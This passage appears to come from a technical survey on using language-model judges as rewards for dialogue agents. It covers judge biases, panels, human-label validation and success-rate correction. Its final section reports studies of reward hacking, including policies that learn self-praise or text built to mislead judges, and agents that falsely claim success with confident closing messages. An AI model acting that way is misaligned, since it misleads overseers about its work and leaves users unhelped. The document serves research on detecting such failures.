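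A designer can measure the effect of length by adding sentences with no new content to the agent's replies, leaving the other party's replies unchanged, and scoring both versions. To test the effect of fluency, the designer can rewrite the agent's replies in plain or slightly clumsy language with the same content. In tutoring and negotiation, the verdict should stay the same. It should also stay the same in emotional support. Clumsy wording could make a real patient feel worse, but the question is about the patient's state, and the patient's replies have not changed.

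A limit on reply length, like the one in PPDPP, removes most of the opportunity for this bias. Hiding the agent's replies from the judge would remove more, but it works only when the user's words contain the evidence of whether the goal was reached. In a negotiation, for example, the judge needs to see both sides to know what the parties agreed.

### Missing knowledge of the subject

A judge model that lacks knowledge of the subject has to base its verdict on other signs, such as a confident tone or a satisfied student. Its ten verdicts may split if it is uncertain, which would reveal the problem, but all ten will agree if it is confidently wrong.

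People also give high ratings to conversations that reach wrong answers. In the mathematics tutoring data that Bodhwani and colleagues used, people rated 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those had wrong answers. The students presumably needed tutoring because they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge has the same problem, as two judges did with Italian in 2023.

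Small models are most likely to lack the necessary ability. Biskupski and Kleber required an F1 score of at least 0.85 from smaller models, and only one model with 8 billion parameters or fewer passed. Among strong models, what the judge can see may matter more than small differences in ability. When Bodhwani and colleagues had their judges attempt the customer-service tasks themselves, GPT-5.4 did worst, solving 77%. But it ranked the agents as well as any other judge when it could see their actions.

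A designer can test the judge's knowledge separately from its reading comprehension. For tutoring, the designer can give the judge correct and incorrect translations without any conversation around them. Errors on this test will recur in training, and their pattern shows which kinds of sentence the judge gets wrong. The most direct remedy is to include the correct answer in the prompt. But a single reference translation can lead the judge to reject other correct ones, and emotional support has no set of correct answers to include.

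### Details lost in long conversations

In a longer conversation, the judge has to find the decisive sentence among more text. A patient may mention early on that the real problem is a debt and then spend ten turns discussing sleep. A judge that gives too much weight to recent turns could report that the problem is solved because the patient is sleeping better.

The risk is small in PPDPP, where conversations last at most eight short turns. It is larger in CSTPO, which allows 30 turns, and in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, which allows 70. A judge can also miss details for reasons other than length. CSTPO's judge overlooked a seller's condition even though the seller had repeated it in the last message.

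A designer can test for lost details by placing one decisive fact at different points in the same conversation. For example, the patient could say at turn 2, turn 10 or turn 20 that they have already resigned. If nothing else in the conversation depends on when they say it, the verdict should be the same each time. Adding small talk tests the effect of length separately from position.

*ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle several requests in one dialogue, reduces how much the judge reads. For each request, the judge sees only the relevant part of the conversation, the agent's actions and the final answer, and is told to ignore success elsewhere in the dialogue. This suits separate requests, such as booking a hotel and then a taxi. Emotional support conversations are harder to divide, because a remark at the beginning may change the meaning of one at the end. A running summary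 could preserve such remarks, but the model that writes it can leave out the same details the judge would have missed.

### How much a panel of judges adds

The usual remedy for one judge's biases is to ask several different judges. This works to the extent that their errors differ. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between pairs, their average is about as precise as that of

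$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\bar\rho$ at 0, nine judges are worth nine. With $\bar\rho$ at 1, they are worth one. As more judges join, the value approaches a ceiling of $1/\bar\rho$.

Besides Kohli's study, two more from 2026 used this formula. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used judges to compare pairs of answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check labels for online products.

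| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | Classifying sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | Checking product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Comparing answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Comparing answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |

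Averaging nine judges would reduce the typical random error by two-thirds if the judges were independent, but with a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the reduction is only about a third. Neither figure accounts for a bias that affects every judge on every item, such as a general leniency towards polite users, which no number of judges would average out.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's study, however, each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the temperature from 0 to 0.5 made little difference, with the nine judges still worth only 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason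 step by step reduced this to 1.9.

Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, and the annotators were divided on many items. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

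A panel isn't always more accurate than its best member. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, beat every individual judge. Finding the best judge requires labelled examples, so a panel is still a reasonable choice for a team that has none.

Making a panel of judges more independent can also make it less accurate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the strongest models tended to share mistakes with one another but not with small models. Six strong judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small judges raised this to 3.8. On general questions, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On safety questions, the larger panel did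 better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. This is probably because the small judges were much weaker than the strong ones on the general questions but only slightly weaker on the safety questions.

Letting judges debate is riskier than averaging their separate verdicts. In tests by Feng and colleagues, panels of different models contradicted themselves 2% to 13% less often than their best member. But when several copies of Qwen3-4B debated in different roles, contradictions on the easy version rose from 12.9% to 33.4%.

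The evidence from whole conversations is also discouraging. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at 87 pairs of customer-service agents whose real success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The best single judge ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of them, or 31%. The average of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also got 27 wrong. The judges tended to err on the same pairs.

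Leaving out pairs whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise worked better, reducing the error rate on the remaining pairs to 14.8%. A training loop could similarly skip an update when the conversations in a group have almost the same score, though the model would then learn nothing from them.

To measure how much a panel helps on its own task, a team needs conversations with known outcomes. It marks each judge's errors, calculates the correlation between every pair of judges and enters the average in the formula. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items. A judge that is somewhat less accurate but makes different mistakes may be worth adding. A program that checks even part of the outcome, such as whether a booking exists, probably adds more than another language model, because polite or fluent text doesn't affect its result.

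## Checking the judge against human labels

To measure how often the judge is wrong overall, people have to read a sample of conversations and decide whether each one reached its goal, because tests for single biases don't measure the overall error rate.

### Collecting the labels

The conversations should come from the policy in training, talking to the same simulated user, as when choosing a threshold. A random sample gives the judge's error rates. The team should also label some hard cases, such as conversations with split verdicts, scores near the threshold or a deal with a condition attached, and report them separately, because errors are probably more common there. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics tutoring, with 100 clean dialogues and 100 borderline ones.

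False completions can occur only in conversations that fail, and a random sample may contain few of those. One solution is to sample equal numbers of accepted and rejected conversations, then weight the results by how often the judge accepts. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer programs, sampled 480 runs of each kind. People confirmed full success in 475 of the accepted runs and found 25 full successes among the rejected ones. Those 25 are 5.2% of the sampled rejections, but the share of all successes that the judge missed depends on its acceptance rate. That share is 5% if the judge accepts half of all runs and 17% if it accepts a fifth.

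At least two people should label each conversation, using the judge's own question and options. If they answered a different question, a disagreement with the judge could come from the wording. The team then measures how well the people agree with one another. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both choose "solved" most of the time will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

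$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of conversations on which the two labels match, and $p_e$ is the share expected to match if each person assigned labels at random in the same proportions. If both people label 90% of conversations "solved", chance alone gives 82% agreement, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. A low kappa between people often means that the question is unclear, and the team should fix the wording before attributing errors to the judge.

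In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone-operating agents. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of the runs and settled their disagreements by discussion. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a fourth, senior annotator decided the cases on which the other three disagreed most.

The team should keep the original labels too, because they show which cases were disputed. In *ScopeBench* (2026), five people and a judge assessed whether agents had gone beyond their permitted task. The judge matched the people on 67 of the 68 runs on which all five agreed. It raised nine false alarms, but in eight of them one or two people had also seen a violation.

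Annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they label a dialogue. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people label web tasks blind, then showed them the judge's verdict and scores. The annotators changed 16.6% of their labels on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, and their agreement with the judge rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. Many of the changes may have been right, since the judge's output could reveal a failure that the annotator had missed. But the higher kappa doesn't measure independent agreement. Showing annotators the verdict afterwards is a good way to find labeling mistakes, as long as the team also reports the agreement from the blind labels.

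For emotional support, the choice of annotators matters too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters looked for particular behaviours in supportive replies, and individual raters agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations from 0.08 to 0.29. Their majority vote found only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that two experts had both marked. The raters judged the content of replies rather than whether a patient improved, but the results suggest that two untrained readers may be too few.

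### Measuring the judge's errors

Comparing the judge's decisions with the agreed labels gives four counts: true completions ($T$), false completions ($F$), missed completions ($M$) and correct rejections ($N$). The usual measures are

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{T}{T+M}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{N}{N+F}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T+F+M}$$

Sensitivity is the share of successful conversations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsuccessful ones that it rejects. A specificity of 0.90 means the judge accepts 10% of unsuccessful conversations.

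F1 does not include $N$, so it can't show what share of the failures the judge accepted. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example from a different kind of task, where people and two judges labelled 130 readouts from a coding model as faithful or not. People rejected only eight. GPT-5 accepted seven of those, yet its F1 works out at 0.97 because it was right about almost all the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted two of the eight and had an F1 of 0.98. Kappa separated the judges much better, at 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.69 for Claude.

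Rosset and colleagues' results show the same problem when judges decide whether agents have completed web tasks. They compared their own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two earlier ones on 140 runs that experts had labelled.

| Judge and model | F1 | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 10% | 44% |
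| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.74 | 22% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 1% | 32% |

WebVoyager with GPT-4o and WebJudge have almost the same F1, but WebVoyager accepts twice as many failures. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 made WebVoyager's judge much stricter and slightly lowered its F1, but the change might still help a training loop. The Universal Verifier's 1% is probably optimistic, because its designer used the same 140 runs to improve it. On 106 runs that outside annotators labelled, it accepted 8% of failures and missed 31% of successes.

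The share of declared successes that are false depends on how often the agent succeeds, so specificity alone does not determine it. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and 80 of 100 conversations succeeded, it will accept 76 real successes and 2 failures, so about 3% of its declared successes will be false. If only 20 succeeded, it will accept 19 real successes and 8 failures, and about 30% will be false. The same judge therefore gives a much less reliable reward early in training, when most conversations fail.

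### PPDPP's check and what 50 conversations can show

Deng and colleagues had people label 50 simulated conversations for each of PPDPP's three tasks, and compared ChatGPT, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat as judges. All three did well on negotiation and emotional support, but Vicuna and LLaMA-2 failed on tutoring because their training data contained little Italian. ChatGPT, which became the judge, had F1 scores between 93 and 95 with ten verdicts.

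These scores measure how well the judge chose among the listed options. In emotional support, they therefore combine errors that hardly matter, such as choosing "worse" instead of "same", with more serious confusions between "better" and "solved". Deng and colleagues don't report sensitivity, specificity or how many people labelled the conversations. The kappa of 0.72 they report between annotators comes from a separate check of the simulated users.

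Fifty conversations also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a judge is right on a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ conversations, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for its long-run accuracy:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. A judge that is right on 47 of 50 could have a true accuracy anywhere from 84% to 98%. With 188 right out of 200, the range narrows to 90% to 97%.

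The uncertainty about false completions is greater, because only failed conversations can be used to estimate their rate. If about 85% of the conversations had succeeded, as in PPDPP's final emotional support results, a sample of 50 would contain about eight failures. A judge that correctly rejected all eight could still have a specificity as low as 68%. If the sample had 50 failures and the judge rejected 45, the range for specificity would be 79% to 96%. A team that wants to know its judge's false completion rate should therefore choose a sample large enough to include enough failures.

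### PPDPP's human comparison

In Deng and colleagues' 100-conversation comparison, annotators preferred PPDPP overall to its three rivals. For emotional support, they also judged which system was better at identifying the problem, comforting and making suggestions. PPDPP won most of these comparisons but lost on comforting to Ask-an-Expert, a method that consults a language model for advice on strategy. Annotators preferred Ask-an-Expert's comforting in 27% of cases and PPDPP's in 14%, with the rest tied. On suggestions, they preferred PPDPP by 52% to 12%.

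The annotators' overall preferences ranked PPDPP's three rivals in the same order as the judge did, in both negotiation and emotional support. In negotiation, the judge gave PPDPP a deal rate of 61%, compared with 53% for ProCoT, 45% for Ask-an-Expert and 36% for ICL-AIF. The annotators preferred PPDPP to these rivals by 6, 13 and 58 percentage points, respectively. In emotional support, the judge's success rates put each rival only one conversation apart from the next, so the match there could easily be luck.

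This is some evidence that the judge ranks systems as people would. It is weak evidence about the judge's error rate, because the annotators chose the better of two systems and did not decide whether a patient's problem had been solved. One system could win even if neither helped the patient. A higher success rate also doesn't imply more comfort. The judge rated 85% of PPDPP's support conversations as successful and 80% of Ask-an-Expert's, but the annotators found PPDPP's comforting weaker. Perhaps the judge gave more credit for suggestions, or perhaps the patients did improve more with PPDPP. Labels on the patient's final state would help to distinguish these explanations.

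### Screening candidate judges in stages

Labelled data also lets a team rule out unsuitable judges with little effort. Biskupski and Kleber started with 37 models and tested them for format, correctness and stability, in that order, so that only models that passed the easier tests went on to the more demanding ones.

The researchers first tested whether each model could follow the required format. Each model judged 15 harmless items at temperature 0.5 and passed if at least 90% of its replies were valid JSON. Thirty models passed. The researchers then tested correctness with five types of prompt on about 30 items from each of eight datasets. Twelve models and three prompt types remained for the full test on all 534 items, where GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. To test stability, the researchers had each remaining judge repeat the full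 set five times at temperature 0. Every combination of model and prompt was at least 95.5% consistent across runs.

The order of the stages is also useful for dialogue judges. Some models that passed the first stage later broke the format, answering "somewhat similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not similar". Content filters also blocked so many inputs about harmful topics that the researchers had to drop OpenAI's o-series models. A judge for emotional support could have the same problem with conversations about self-harm, and a format test on harmless items would not reveal it.

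The stability test is the least informative for a system like PPDPP, which averages ten verdicts, because running the test at temperature 0 removes most of the variation that the averaging is meant to handle. Some smaller models were also more consistent than GPT-4o but made more mistakes. The labels came from one annotator and covered single English replies, so the F1 of 0.96 doesn't measure accuracy on conversations of several turns.

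### How judges do on conversations with a goal

Some of the best agreement between judges and human labels comes from mathematics tutoring. In *MisconceptDialogue*, language models tutored a simulated student who held a specific misconception, and the student then attempted a new problem. Three people labelled each of the 200 dialogues, and the paper compares their majority label with the verdicts of four judges. The published success and agreement rates are enough to work out each judge's errors.

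| Judge | Clean: false completions among 12 failures | Clean: missed among 88 successes | Borderline: false completions among 25 failures | Borderline: missed among 75 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The judges made more errors on borderline dialogues, mostly by rejecting successes. GPT-5-mini, which also played the student, had the most false completions. It may have been lenient towards its own text, but the counts are too small to establish that. The judges' kappa with the majority label was 0.74 to 0.91, well above the average of 0.51 to 0.55 between individual annotators. This doesn't show that the judges are better than people, because the majority label of three annotators is less erratic than any one annotator's labels.

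A simple program that compared the student's answer with the correct one as text did much worse, missing 38 of the 88 clean successes. It marked 42.1% of 2,250 dialogues as successful, while GPT-5-mini marked 81.3%.

Results for agents that carry out tasks are more mixed. In *ToolTurns*, the judge's kappa with people was 0.68 for whether a task succeeded and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents that ask users about their preferences, reports 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.94 on 100 runs. However, only one person labelled each run, so agreement between people could not be measured. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three judges sorted 126 runs by computer-operating agents into four outcomes and matched people 88% to 92% of the time. The judges rarely disagreed with people about whether the task had succeeded, but disagreed more often about whether the agent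 had evidence for its answer.

A judge's accuracy depends on its design as well as its model. On 128 runs in *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that assessed the whole run passed 79 individual criteria wrongly, while one with another design wrongly passed 188.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found much less favourable results. The study tested whether five judges could distinguish real successes from failures in which the agent had claimed success, using customer-service conversations in which a program had checked the database. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving the judge the full task description didn't solve the problem. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing statements, such as a message that a refund had gone through.

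The test is deliberately hard because it leaves out failures that the agent admitted, which are easier to recognise. The judges were also older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, the remaining failures are the ones most likely to become false completions in training. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks, but only about 0.7 when transferred between airline and retail conversations. The classifier is therefore useful mainly to a team that already has labelled conversations from its own domain.

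The evidence for emotional support is weaker. In *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a small model, Gemma 2 9B, rated how well crisis-counselling conversations had ended, on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers then read 50 pairs of conversations and chose the one in each pair that had ended better, agreeing with the model on 47. The conversations in each pair differed by at least two points, so the test left out close cases. It therefore can't show how well PPDPP's judge distinguishes "feels better" from "solved", which are neighbouring options.

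### Correcting a success rate

Once a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the success rate that the judge reports. The judge accepts two kinds of conversation, real successes that it recognises and failures that it mistakes for successes:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

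$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge reports 85% success, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.75 / 0.85, or 88%. With a specificity of 0.60, it is 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. The correction can go either way because missed completions lower the reported rate and false completions raise it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two errors cancel when the true rate equals

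$$\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{specificity}) + (1-\text{sensitivity})}$$

The judge overstates success below this point and understates it above. The point is 67% in the first example and 89% in the second.

The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Write $o$ for the observed rate, $c$ for the corrected rate, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity. With $n$ test conversations, $m_1$ labelled successes and $m_0$ labelled failures, the variance is approximately

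$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \frac{\dfrac{o(1-o)}{n} + (1-c)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + c^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

With 130 test conversations, 150 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures, the 95% interval is 80% to 96% if the judge's specificity is 0.90, and 69% to 95% if it is 0.60. An interval calculated from the observed 85% alone is narrower, at 79% to 91%, but it ignores the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues add a slight adjustment for small samples.

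Another option is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct a judge that compared reviewers' comments on scientific papers, resampling whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. A dialogue team should likewise resample whole conversations instead of turns.

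The formula can also help decide how many successes and failures to label. In the first example, labelling about five successes for every failure gives the most precise corrected rate, because most conversations succeed and errors in sensitivity therefore matter more. That ratio is a poor choice for a team that mainly wants to know how often its training loop rewards failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

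The correction treats the human labels as correct and requires the judge to accept successes more often than failures. If the difference is small, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result. The error rates must also be for the program's final decision, after sampling, averaging, the threshold and repeated checks.

The final decision matters because it may not take into account the problems the judge noted. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found that the automated check for a food-ordering agent in Singapore had passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a possible bug in 125, but the program never used those notes to decide whether a conversation passed. The correction can't help when every conversation passes.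 With the error rates from the first example, it turns an observed success rate of 100% into 106%.

The judge must also have the same sensitivity and specificity on the test conversations as on the labelled ones, although the share of successes may differ. This assumption is likely to fail when a team uses one set of labels for several agents. Suppose agent A actually succeeds in 70% of conversations and agent B in 66%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B, perhaps because B's failures sound more reassuring. The observed success rates are then 69.5% for A and 72.9% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% for A and 74% for B, which wrongly puts B four points ahead.

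In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data from two models answering the same biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler recommends checking this quantity for each model before sharing error rates between them. The same caution applies to one policy at different stages of training, because its conversations change as it learns.

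An alternative, PPI++, starts from the success rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. In its simplest form, if people accept 80% of the labelled conversations and the judge accepts 84% of the same ones and 85% of the test set, the estimate is 80 + (85 − 84), or 81%. PPI++ needs human labels for every agent. In Fiedler's simulations it remained reliable with weak judges, unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction. But Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that methods of this kind can be biased if the labelled and test conversations differ in their share of successes, a difference the Rogan–Gladen correction allows for. PPI++ is the safer choice when a team can label a random sample of each agent's test conversations, while the Rogan–Gladen correction suits a labelled sample deliberately chosen to include extra failures.

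Whichever method a team uses, it should publish the observed and corrected rates with an interval, along with the four counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Readers also need the number of annotators and their kappa. The team should report the judge's version and threshold as well, because the correction applies only to that judge with those settings.

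## How training can exploit the judge

A policy can gain reward from the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Because training favours moves that the judge overrates, the judge's error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards.

Training can make a judge's small error rate much larger. Suppose that in 4 of every 100 conversations, a patient who is no better replies warmly to reassurance, and the judge always scores these conversations as solved. If it is right about the other 96, its accuracy is 96%. If training spreads this pattern to half of all conversations, the same judge's accuracy falls to 50%, while the reported success rate may keep rising.

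### Which errors a policy finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's errors a policy learns to exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict on each answer as the only reward. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it, so they multiplied the two rates:

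$$E = N \cdot p \cdot f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of responses that contain the trick, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and is wrongly accepted 30% of the time produces an average of 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 1% and is accepted 60% of the time produces 1.5, so the policy should learn the first trick sooner even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

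Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 training runs with seven judges. As predicted, the first trick to spread had the highest $E$ in all 12, but it had the highest $f$ in only six. Using the judge's accuracy before training to predict which tricks would spread was worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.379. Judges sometimes credit answers with no real content, and a more accurate judge can do so more often. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% was exploited in one.

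Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false reward has the most influence under GRPO. This suggests that a dialogue policy trained the same way is most likely to learn bad behavior from dialogues with its most difficult patients.

However, the untrained model produced these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. Without these added examples, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. PPDPP's policy couldn't produce such answers because it only picks moves. But it may use every move on its list from the start. If the judge overrates the conversations that follow one of those moves, the policy could exploit that error without first having to discover a rare behavior.

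### Rewards that rose while quality fell

Several experiments from 2026 tracked a policy with a second measure that was not used in training. In these experiments, the policy writes single responses, usually to medical or scientific questions. It has more freedom than PPDPP's policy because it writes its own text.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave each question a list of criteria and had GPT-4o-mini decide which ones an answer met. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the same answers. The reward calculated from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts rose steeply, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts improved much less and levelled off. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had started to credit since the previous check, the share that all three panel judges rejected rose during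 training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit for part of a requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A dialogue judge makes the second mistake when it infers from a patient's thanks that the problem is solved.

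In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a second judge's scores eventually fell during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score it every 20 steps. On difficult medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A constant difference in strictness can't explain this, because the two scores would then rise and fall together.

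Neither experiment could isolate one error and follow its effect, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added errors to the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to get the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

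The policy learned to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good responses. In the instruction-following task, the chosen words were slightly more common in good responses, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good responses, and exploitation began at step 478. If the same holds for conversations, a policy would learn early to exploit a judge that favors gratitude, because patients who have been helped often say thank you.

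Choosing the judge that agrees best with a trusted one is not a reliable defence either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the trusted judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning, most policies reached the maximum of 9 points from them while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. The largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with GPT-OSS-120B. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring agreed slightly less, at 0.86, but policies trained on its scores also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

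But these high scores were also misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs from one such policy and found that it consistently used text designed to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, where it beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. An independent judge can therefore have the same weakness that the policy has learned to exploit.

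### DPDP, a search guided by the judge

A program can also exploit a judge without any training, by searching for replies that the judge scores highly. In *Planning Like Human*, He, Liao and colleagues (2024) built DPDP, which combines a trained policy like PPDPP's with a tree search like GDP-Zero's. The policy chooses the next move unless its top two moves have similar probabilities, in which case the search chooses. DPDP uses PPDPP's prompts for the judge and the simulated user, and the same version of ChatGPT plays both.

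Rakib and colleagues repeat DPDP's striking results in their comparison with DialogXpert, and the figures match the original paper.

| | PPDPP | DPDP, policy only | DPDP, search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, success rate | 84.6% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Emotional support, average turns | 4.56 | 3.61 | 2.13 |
| Tutoring, success rate | 84.1% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Negotiation, deal rate | 61.2% | 74.5% | 97.3% |
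| Negotiation, sale-to-list ratio | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The negotiation result can occur even if the judge makes no mistakes, because a deal at a poor price is still a deal. The ratio per completed deal was 0.28 for the search and 0.55 for the policy, so the search closed more sales by accepting about half the discount. He et al. suggest that the search compromises more readily because it ends the negotiation once the result passes a threshold. On average, the buyer did worse with the search than with the policy, even though the policy lost a quarter of its sales. A perfectly accurate judge would not have corrected this, because the fault lies in the search's objective.

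Emotional support is harder to interpret. The search plans with the same models that later play the patient and judge the conversation, and PPDPP's settings keep the role-players at temperature 0, so its simulations should closely resemble the real test. If each of the eight support strategies independently has a 40% chance of producing a reply that passes, at least one will pass in $1-0.6^8$, or 98%, of cases. But if the patient is no better and each strategy independently has a 10% chance of leading the judge to mark the goal as reached, at least one will do so in 57% of cases, and a search that follows the scores will tend to pick that strategy.

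However, an easy test could also produce a success rate of 99%. DPDP gives "feels better" a value of 0.1, and a later paper from the same group lists 0.1 as PPDPP's threshold. If DPDP used that threshold, ten verdicts of "feels better" were enough to end a conversation. The search also succeeded in 98.5% of support conversations when it started with no preference among the moves. In tutoring, where the judge checks for a correct translation, removing the trained preferences lowered success to 77.0%. This suggests that many different moves could pass the emotional support test.

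Stricter tests give much worse results. *Simulating Before Planning* used a threshold of 0.6, patients with varied personalities and a newer model for the role-players. In this setup, PPDPP needed 7.65 turns on average, and GDP-Zero's search succeeded in 59.5% of support conversations, below the 64.0% for a language model with no planner. In DPDP's tests, a search with initial preferences from ChatGPT, as in GDP-Zero, had succeeded in 97.7%. Too much changed between the two tests to isolate the effect of the threshold, but the near-perfect scores depended on the test conditions.

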